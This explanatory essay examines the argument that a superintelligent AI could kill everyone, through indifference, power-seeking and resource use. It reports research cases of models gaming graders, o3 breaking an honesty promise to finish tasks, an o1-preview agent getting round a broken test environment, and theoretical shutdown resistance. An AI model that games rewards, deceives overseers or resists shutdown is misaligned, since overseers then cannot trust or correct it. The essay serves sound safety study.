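# How Superintelligent AI Could Cause Human Extinction: Indifference, Conflicting Preferences and Power

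## What the extinction argument says

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think that a future AI far more capable than today's could kill everyone. They expect it to steer the world towards outcomes that nobody asked for, and people could die because they were in the way or because they could not live in the world it created. They doubt that anyone could stop it by then. Few of them expect it to hate anyone. The best-known recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president.

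Some critics doubt that anyone will build a superintelligent AI soon. Others expect engineers to get its aims right, or expect humans to stay in control. Still others think AI may well take over the world but see no strong reason why it would then kill everyone. This last objection is easy to miss because writers on the subject often use "takeover", "loss of control" and "extinction" as though they meant the same thing.

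### Superintelligence, preferences and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans, and than humanity's organisations, at nearly every kind of thinking and planning. The definition includes organisations because a large company or an army can do things that no individual could, and an AI that only outperformed each individual would still have to contend with them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in their book of a machine "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

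The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use it for a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They describe superintelligence as far more capable, "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". Nobody has built a superintelligent system. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, and expected dates have since moved much closer.

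In this debate, a preference is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards. The usual example is Stockfish, a chess program that beats any human player. It guards its queen, sets traps, and finds another way to win if the opponent tries something new. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wanting" to win. The word is useful because it lets people predict confidently that Stockfish will win, even if they can't predict any of its moves. It doesn't imply that Stockfish is conscious or feels eagerness or disappointment. Readers who dislike talk of machine goals can follow Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, and stipulate an AI that acts autonomously in pursuit of some end, which companies have strong incentives to build.

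An AI is misaligned if it has preferences that go against what its makers intended. Such an AI may be extremely good at achieving its goals, in which case its competence makes it dangerous. Alignment in this narrow sense does not guarantee good behaviour, since an aligned AI would also help a malicious owner.

### Takeover, disempowerment, extinction and existential catastrophe

A takeover occurs when misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. Disempowerment is broader and includes any loss of human control over the future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the 8.3 billion people now alive would not be extinction, because about 83 million people would survive. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

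Yudkowsky and Soares tell a parable about an AI takeover that leaves people alive. Mink is an imaginary chatbot programmed to maximise user engagement. In the simplest version, which Scott Alexander retells on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people and forces them to chat with it around the clock while expressing constant delight. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a toy example, too simple to be a forecast. People would be completely disempowered, which would be an existential catastrophe even though the species survived. In milder cases, AI rulers might leave people fed and healthy but irrelevant. Whether humanity would then have lost most of its prospects is a matter of judgement.

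Humans could go extinct without an AI takeover. Suppose a small sect asks an obedient AI to design a virus, and the virus kills everyone, including the sect. The AI has not seized power or pursued any aim its users did not give it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat the misuse of aligned AI as a danger as serious as misalignment, and they argue that many techniques for aligning AI plausibly make misuse easier.

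Humanity can also lose power without AI seizing it. Alexander thinks humans might gradually fade into the background, as kings and nobles did in the modern era.

Some academic definitions deliberately combine these outcomes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "AGI takeover catastrophe" to cover both humanity's loss of control over its future and human extinction, which suits their purpose because they want to avoid both. But showing that such a catastrophe would happen is not enough to show that anyone would die.

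### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the case for extinction is as follows.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its preferences are not the ones its makers intended.
3. Pursuing those preferences uses up what people need to live, or makes people worth removing, or targets people directly.
4. Nothing else gives the AI enough reason to spare them.
5. The AI has the power to carry this through against whatever resistance people offer.

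If all five premises hold, everyone dies. Premise 3 contains three routes to that result, any one of which is enough. Premise 4 has to rule out every reason the AI might have to spare people: that they are useful to it, that it cares about them a little, or that it expects to gain by leaving them alone. Premise 5 requires more than military victory, because an AI that can defeat every army may still fail to reach every survivor.

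Premises 1, 2 and 5 provide much of the case for expecting a takeover when combined with the claim that power is an instrumental goal, something worth having because it helps with almost any other aim. The argument also needs premises 3 and 4 to conclude that humans would go extinct, so someone who doubts either of them can expect a takeover with some confidence and still think that most people would survive it.

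The argument needs all five premises to hold, so modest doubts about each can make it much less likely that they all do. If P₁ is the probability of the first premise, P₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and each later P is the probability of its premise given all the earlier ones, then the probability that all five hold is P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅. If each is 80 per cent, the product is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Conditioning on the earlier premises matters because the later ones look more likely in a world where an AI has already turned out to be misaligned and to seek resources than they do now. The product covers only this route to extinction, not cases like the sect and its virus.

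The conclusion is conditional too, hence the "If" in the book's title. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think extinction is inevitable. They want governments to keep premise 1 false through an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down research that could lead to superintelligence.

### Four attitudes an AI could have to humans

Much of the dispute over premises 3 and 4 turns on what weight, if any, the AI's preferences would give to human life.

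| Attitude | Weight on human life | Why people might die |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | None, for or against | The AI uses the land, energy or matter they depend on |
| Seeing humans as an obstacle | None for its own sake, but people could interfere | The AI removes them to protect something else it prefers |
| Direct conflict | Against, for its own sake | The AI prefers a world where living humans are absent or changed beyond recognition |
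| Slight concern | A little in favour | Sparing them costs more than the concern is worth to the AI |

An indifferent AI can come to treat humans as an obstacle without any change in its preferences if they become able to switch it off or compete with it for something. In a direct conflict, by contrast, the AI would have a reason to act against people even if they were powerless and took up no room. A later version of the Mink parable comes close to direct conflict. Mink prefers synthetic chat partners to real ones, kills all the humans and spends the rest of time talking to AIs it has designed to be perfectly delighted.

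A familiar comparison for AI indifference is how people treat orangutans. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, included in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), most people bear orangutans no ill will, but people destroy their habitat anyway because they want the land. Strictly, the comparison fits slight concern better than indifference, because most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, other things being equal, and people still destroy the forest. Orangutans are not extinct, so both sides of the extinction debate can use the example.

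### Where the argument came from

Warnings that machines would supplant people are older than computers. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) starts with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for the destruction of every machine. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that machines would at some stage "take control", but not that they would cause human extinction. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race".

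Later writers usually cite Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Good had drafted by April 1963. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Those activities include designing machines, so the first such machine would design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Muehlhauser records that by 1970 Good was describing a future in which machines took over and people became "redundant and ultimately extinct".

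Good left open why a machine might fail to be docile. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave a reason that requires neither malice nor accident. He argued that unless its designers take great care, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he explained the resistance to being turned off. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

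The most quoted line in the debate dates from the same year. In the chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People now repeat the line as a general motto about indifference, but Yudkowsky meant the atoms literally. It comes from a passage on how an AI could use molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, to rework all the matter in the solar system.

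The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the volume containing that chapter, gave the case its academic form in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung name Bostrom and Omohundro as the most influential defenders of the claim that power and resources are useful for a wide range of final goals.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was kept short because, according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The signers listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023)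 include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Signing did not commit anyone to the five premises, because the statement mentions neither superintelligence nor misalignment, and someone who feared only AI-designed plagues could have signed it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which Little, Brown published on 16 September 2025, makes a much stronger claim. If anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The first part gives their reasoning. The second tells the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually builds self-replicating microscopic factories. The third discusses what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer Sable's story as a prediction.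 They distinguish "hard calls", such as the route a superintelligence would take, from "easy calls", such as who would win.

The book became a New York Times best-seller, but reviewers were divided and disagreed with different premises. Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the responses in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. The writer Matthew Yglesias doubts premise 1, at least for the near future, but agrees that releasing a superintelligence at the present level of understanding would be profoundly dangerous. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, praised the policy proposals but doubted that the current path leads to extinction. The economist Robin Hanson thought the reasoning behind premise 2 went much too far, since it seemed to imply that training tells us nothing about what a mind will want later. Mowshowitz replied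 that the book did not make so strong a claim.

Sympathetic readers also had complaints. Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a chore to read but expressed hope that it would wake people up. Alexander admired its treatment of misalignment but wondered whether that was the step most people doubted. Kraus, in Lawfare, judged the thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. All three bear on whether an AI would end up in control against our wishes. Kraus does not ask whether an AI already in control would go on to kill everyone, which is the question premises 3 and 4 address.

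## Why an AI might want things its makers did not choose, and want power

Premise 2 requires that an AI can end up with preferences its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers do not write a modern AI's preferences into it. A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable settings, which are tuned by training. Most of that training teaches the model to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the settings so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader is often another program, such as one that runs tests on code. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but the preferences the system ends up with are a by-product of this process.

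### How training can miss its target

Developers often reward a stand-in for their real goal because the goal itself is hard to measure. If an AI can score well on the stand-in without achieving the goal, the developers have misspecified the reward. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a simulated gardening agent that scored higher when it saw fewer dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

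An AI can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, because more than one goal may fit what happened in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a game that Thorstad also describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Because picking up keys went along with success, the agent came to pursue keys as well as chests. In levels full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

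These were small programs in toy worlds, but large language models cheat too. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers still report reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing the task as intended, in recent leading models. Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat less visibly, because undetected cheating still earns a reward. Hu and colleagues instead confined what a model learned from detected cheating to one set of parameters, then deleted those parameters. This prevented the cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect, but they tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

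A system that cheats on a test may only have learned some tricks that happened to raise its score, so cheating does not show that it prefers high scores. Those tricks are not much use in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a system that steers towards high scores will look for new ways to get them.

### Testing whether a model aims at its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models have a preference for reward. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is hard to detect, because a reward-seeker behaves just like a well-aligned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. So the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their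 behaviour changed to match.

Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured a certain style of code, while users or OpenAI's leadership favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If both copies then used the style their own grader favoured, the model was following the grader over the users or leadership. The documents had to include this conflict because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotes might reasonably guess that users liked them too.

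They tested the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. When they applied it to o3, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little during training.

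In another test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows the share of runs in which it did so.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time. It became honest when it came to believe that honesty would be rewarded. In some of its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the developers wanted something else. In another example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

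Deliberately training a model to cheat made the effect much larger. In gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues tested only coding tasks, and their versions of o3 had not had the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. The test also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The second kind of model would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader once the grader had no leverage over it.

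In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project done during a training course, and Olmo had a different training run from o3, so it does not refute the o3 result. But it suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

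A related experiment suggests that an AI's bad habits can stay confined to the kind of task in which it learned them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, and refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. However, it would do such things when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was plainly visible. Its good behaviour therefore depended on whether there were clear signs that it was being graded.

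### Why unintended traits spread

A trait can spread during training without anyone rewarding it if attempts that show the trait tend to score better. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20 of every 100 attempts, and 60 per cent of those attempts pass, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If training kept only the passes, 12 of the remaining 44 attempts would show the trait, raising its share from 20 to 27 per cent. After four such rounds, its share would be 56 per cent. Real training algorithms work more gradually, but they push in the same direction.

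In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common even though it was not itself rewarded, and one that tended to accompany poor quality became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have brought. Starting frequency also matters in real training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers could predict how the language model's behaviours would change in reinforcement learning from how common each one was beforehand and how much better it scored than the alternatives. In their formula, the training pressure on a behaviour in each batch is proportional to the product of these two numbers, so even a highly rewarded behaviour grows slowly while it is rare.

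Varied training may explain why attention to the grader does well. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking. Suppose 1,000 rounds of training are spread over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets about 100 rounds of reinforcement. If the same rounds are spread over 1,000 kinds of task, the trick gets about one. Working out what the grader is checking for helps in all 1,000 rounds either way. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result, and with enough variety, reward-seeking wins even if it starts out very rare.

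This mechanism can spread good traits as well as bad ones. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for good conduct in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered. Developers therefore have some influence over which traits spread, but they can use it deliberately only if they know which traits go along with a high score. Reward-seeking is hard to spot because it looks like good behaviour as long as the grader scores correctly.

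### Why power helps with most goals

Bostrom argued in 2012 that we could predict some of an AI's behaviour even if its preferences were unintended and unknown. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, including survival, resources, information, better thinking and open options, and suggests that most if not all of them are forms of power. Another candidate is keeping one's goals unchanged. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, Bostrom's stock example, has reason to stop anyone from changing what it wants, since a version of it that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them.

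Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being turned off, is an informal case of the same reasoning. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in 2021, and Thorstad goes through their proof. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The power of a state is roughly how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the different rewards the states might carry.

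Suppose every option an agent has in state B has a counterpart in state A, and A may offer more. For any assignment of rewards that makes B better, swapping the rewards between the matching states gives another that makes A better. So, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards, at least as many favour A as favour B. If A does offer more options, the share that favours A can be larger. An agent that has shut down can only stay shut down, so for most assignments of rewards some other state is better than being shut down.

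In a simple model, an agent can shut down, which leads to a single end state, or stay on and choose among *k* other end states. We draw the value it puts on each of the *k* + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties don't arise and each end state is equally likely to be its favourite. The agent therefore prefers shutdown with probability 1/(*k* + 1) and prefers to stay on with probability *k*/(*k* + 1). That second probability is 90 per cent with nine other end states and 99 per cent with 99. The agent need not fear shutdown or be attached to survival. It usually prefers to stay on because that is the only way to reach the end state it values most.

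### Is wanting some power enough for catastrophe?

Thorstad grants that power is useful, but does not think it follows that AIs would seize control of the world. He separates three claims: power would help with many goals, many intelligent agents would pursue power, and many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument that AIs would take over needs the third claim, which assumes far more than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

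He argues that the theorem doesn't close this gap. Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open tends to be the best policy, but only conjectured that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. They also define "power" as just the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an AI devoted to saving the whales would want power in that sense.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose that instead of a single shutdown state we offer the agent a large set of harmless states that it can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. He calls this Dreamland. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour going there. The result in the example above can be reversed in the same way. If we divide shutdown into 81 varieties that differ only in the colour of a light on the machine, and keep the nine ways of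 staying on, the agent prefers some form of shutdown with probability 81/90, or 90 per cent. A sensible agent would presumably see the 81 varieties as the same thing, but then we can infer little from the number of states until we know which differences the agent cares about.

Training doesn't assign values at random either. Thorstad observes that most ways of shuffling a decent person's values would produce a monster, but that doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided being one. This is a good objection to treating 90 per cent as a forecast, because the figure describes an agent whose goals we know nothing about, and developers put enormous effort into avoiding that situation.

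Omohundro's argument holds up better than the theorem because it involves no counting, so it doesn't depend on how the states are divided up. If an AI has a goal about the outside world and can advance it by acting further, staying switched on helps. There are exceptions, such as an AI that has finished its task or one that expects a successor to do the work better.

Other philosophers have tried to work out how strong the tendency is. J. Dmitri Gallow, whose results Thorstad and Tarsney both discuss, finds that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count power among them. In his view, an agent may be inclined to choose what leaves more options open, but that is different from making those options as secure as possible. Disempowering humans might close off some options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly considers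 single decisions, whereas the dangerous cases involve sequences of decisions in which an early step makes later ones possible.

Tarsney does model sequences. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random, in a way that treats all final outcomes alike and rules none out. He assumes that the agent then picks the option with the best expected result, judged by those goals. He concludes that there is "an element of truth" in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that this idea often predicts little, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, if an AI had to choose between controlling a country's banks and controlling its laboratories, which option gave it more power would depend on its goals.

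Tarsney argues that the tendency of agents with many different goals to seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Controlling everything includes controlling both the banks and the laboratories, so it is a more powerful position than controlling either one, whatever the agent's goals. The tendency is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of the kind of AI that the extinction argument describes. It is a poor guide to weaker systems, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of what a very powerful one would do.

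In Thorstad's bank example, he has other values that outweigh the money, and an AI might too. He notes that a system that put slightly too much weight on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would have reason to fear it. He thinks that capable systems, which have learned from vast amounts of human writing and understand what people mean, are unlikely to go as badly wrong as the agent that hoarded keys. The o3 results count somewhat against this, since understanding what the developers wanted did not stop the late version from breaking its promise. But breaking a promise to finish a coding task is far less serious than disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to that.

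### Would an AI ever have enough?

An AI might want power but be satisfied with a moderate amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss a version of this objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme power is generally little more useful for achieving a goal than moderate power, and that trying to get it has drawbacks.

In the shutdown example, suppose the value the agent places on each end state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of nine end states is then worth 0.9 on average, and the best of 99 is worth 0.99. If an agent with nine options could fight for all 99, but would end up with something worth 0 if it lost, fighting would be worthwhile on average only if its chance of winning was above about 91 per cent (0.9 ÷ 0.99). Having eleven times as many options raises the value it can expect by only a tenth, so a fairly small risk of losing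 is enough to deter it, though an agent that was almost certain to win would still fight.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two main replies. First, an AI sufficiently superior to humans could disempower them easily, so it would lose little by doing so. Second, the benefits need not level off as they do in the example. They distinguish closed-ended goals, such as having fun tonight, from open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure, which have no limit in time or space. Additional resources keep helping with open-ended goals, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect companies to have strong incentives to build AIs that pursue them.

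They also consider whether an AI might be a bundle of habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, with no overall goal to maximise. They answer that planning is too useful for a highly capable AI to lack, and that an AI that plans would see the value of power. Even a bundle of habits could include power-seeking ones, since training keeps the habits that work.

Yudkowsky argues that training selects against AIs that stop at "enough". His main example in Yudkowsky (2024), *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, is a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview. The model had to break into a piece of software, but the software never started because of a fault in the test. The model scanned the network and found a misconfigured control system it could access. It tried to repair the software, failed, and then launched a new copy instructed to print the secret it was looking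 for. Nobody had trained it for that situation. But OpenAI had rewarded chains of reasoning that reached correct answers to difficult questions, which reinforced noticing errors, backing up and trying another route. Yudkowsky claims that "you by default train the AI to go harder" when you train it on harder problems.

He expects commercial pressure to work the same way. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would count it as a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. He therefore thinks it is not enough for most AIs to be easygoing. Some people retire after making their first million, but others, such as Elon Musk, keep going.

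The evidence supports part of this argument. Developers reward persistence, and persistence carries over to situations that nobody planned for. But pursuing a task relentlessly is different from wanting an unlimited amount of something. The chess engine Stockfish plays relentlessly but pursues nothing outside the chessboard. An AI could be just as relentless about a software bug and stop once it had fixed it, and many tasks that companies will pay for have an end.

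One of Yudkowsky's two arguments for why limits of this sort would fail concerns satisficing, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one. An AI with that aim might build a second AI that does maximise, because the second AI's work would also be good enough. He compares it to a lazy person with tireless genies to do the chores. But this shows only that a satisficer could build a maximiser. Many other plans would also meet its standards, so it would need some reason to choose this one. Caution might be that reason, because an AI that wanted only a modest thing, but wanted to be as sure as possible of keeping it, could go on finding uses for extra resources as protection.

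His other argument is that a trained AI would probably have a messy collection of preferences, and that a single open-ended one among them would be enough for it always to gain a little from more energy. If it has 100 preferences, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the probability that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. If the chance for each is 0.1 per cent, the probability falls to about 10 per cent. Nobody knows the right figure, or whether the chances are independent. An open-ended preference would also have to compete with the other 99, some of which might weigh against taking what other people have, as in Thorstad's bank example.

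Reward-seekers, AIs that aim at whatever training rewards, have the best-documented kind of unintended preference so far, but they may not want much. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, such an AI may care only about the reward for what it is doing at the moment, separate copies generally don't share a goal, and many would be satisfied with modest or trivial resources. That makes them easier to guard against than AIs with long-term plans. Redwood Research still expects vastly superhuman reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk of loss of control. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker might, for example, try to seize the reward process itself.

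Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest as a conditional claim. An AI would have good reason to take as much power as it could if it could plan, had an open-ended preference about the world, had no strong preference against ruling over people, and was nearly certain of winning. If any of those conditions is weaker, a moderate amount of power may suit it better. The experiments support premise 2 but provide much less evidence about open-ended preferences because, as far as anyone has shown, o3 was only trying to get a good grade on the task it was given.

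## How an AI indifferent to people could end human life

An AI indifferent to people could still end human life while pursuing another goal, without ever making a decision about people. People need land, water, sunlight and a narrow range of temperatures. All of these have other uses, and the AI could deprive people of them in pursuing its goal.

### What happens to whatever a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the score they give a robot to maximise depends on only some of them. Each feature has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one feature only by reducing another.

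In a simple example, a world has two goods, food and machines, and a budget of 10 units to divide between them. People need both, so their welfare in the example is the two amounts multiplied together. The robot's score counts only machines.

| Machines | Food | Robot's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

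The score rises with every step down the table. Welfare also rises at first, so someone who checked only the early results would think the robot was doing well.

The robot would not settle on a division of the budget that still left some food, because it could score higher by shifting a little more from food to machines. This holds even if the robot is indifferent to food.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and note that it need not be bad. If food could not fall below 4 units, the robot would end at 6 machines and 4 food, and welfare would be 24, almost the best possible. In their main theorem, the loss has no limit when two conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious harm. Farmland meets the second condition because no law of physics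 keeps it above zero.

The theorem also assumes that every feature uses up resources the robot could use elsewhere. If the robot could get nothing out of farmland, or needed the farmers, it would have no reason to cut food. So the result applies to people only if an AI has some use for the things that keep them alive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The robot could keep everything its score omits unchanged, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list what the score omits. Or people could keep revising the score as the world changes. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and lets them adjust its goal, and an AI that has taken over would do neither.

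### Burning the biosphere and taking the Sun

Soares applied the same reasoning to Earth in 2023. Living things contain energy, which is why animals eat them, and an AI could burn them to achieve its goals faster. The biosphere holds very little energy compared with the Sun, but Soares argues that if the AI took the Sun's energy instead, Earth would lose its light and people would die anyway.

He then argues that the AI doesn't have to choose. For an AI that gives people no weight, it doesn't matter which source is bigger. It matters only whether each one yields more energy than it costs to collect, and if both do, the AI takes both. (He also thinks an AI would want to stop people from building a rival to it, which is a separate reason to remove them.)

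Living things hold far less energy than the Sun supplies. They contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 megajoules per kilogram, about the energy in dry wood, burning all of it would release 2 × 10²² joules. That is 35 years of world energy use at the present rate of about 18 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in about 32 hours, and the Sun emits it in about 50 millionths of a second.

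The biosphere would therefore be a useful store of fuel for an AI that ran on today's power supply, but would add little for one that had covered the planet with solar panels. Power stations already burn wood, so forests at least pass Soares's test. But collecting fuel takes machines and time, and an AI with a limited number of machines would send them first where they gained the most. The biosphere's value as fuel is therefore a reason to expect an indifferent AI to use it up eventually, but not to expect it to start there.

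The Sun is the stronger part of the argument. It shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light reaches Earth's distance *d* it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share is therefore

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R* ÷ 2*d*)²

With *R* = 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and *d* = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure. The rest misses Earth, so an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would have a strong reason to build collectors around the Sun.

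### Heat from industry on Earth

An AI could make Earth too hot for people even without interfering with the Sun. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth gets rid of heat only by radiating it into space.

Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, sets out the physics. Averaged over the globe, Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and a body that radiates 240 watts per square metre has a temperature of about 255 K, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases keep the surface about 33 degrees warmer than that. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. So if machines release heat equal to a fraction *f* of the absorbed sunlight, Earth has to warm until it radiates 1 + *f* times as much:

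warming ≈ 255 K × ((1 + *f*)^(1/4) − 1)

This gives about 0.6 degrees of warming when *f* is 1 per cent and 6 degrees when it is 10 per cent. Keeping the greenhouse effect fixed, as the formula does, is a cautious assumption. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) applies the same fractional increase to the full surface temperature, which gives about 7 degrees at 10 per cent.

This heat has little effect today. Balbi and Lingam estimate it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse effect that people have caused. But if the heat kept doubling, it would soon become significant.

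| Doublings of world energy use | Power (TW) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
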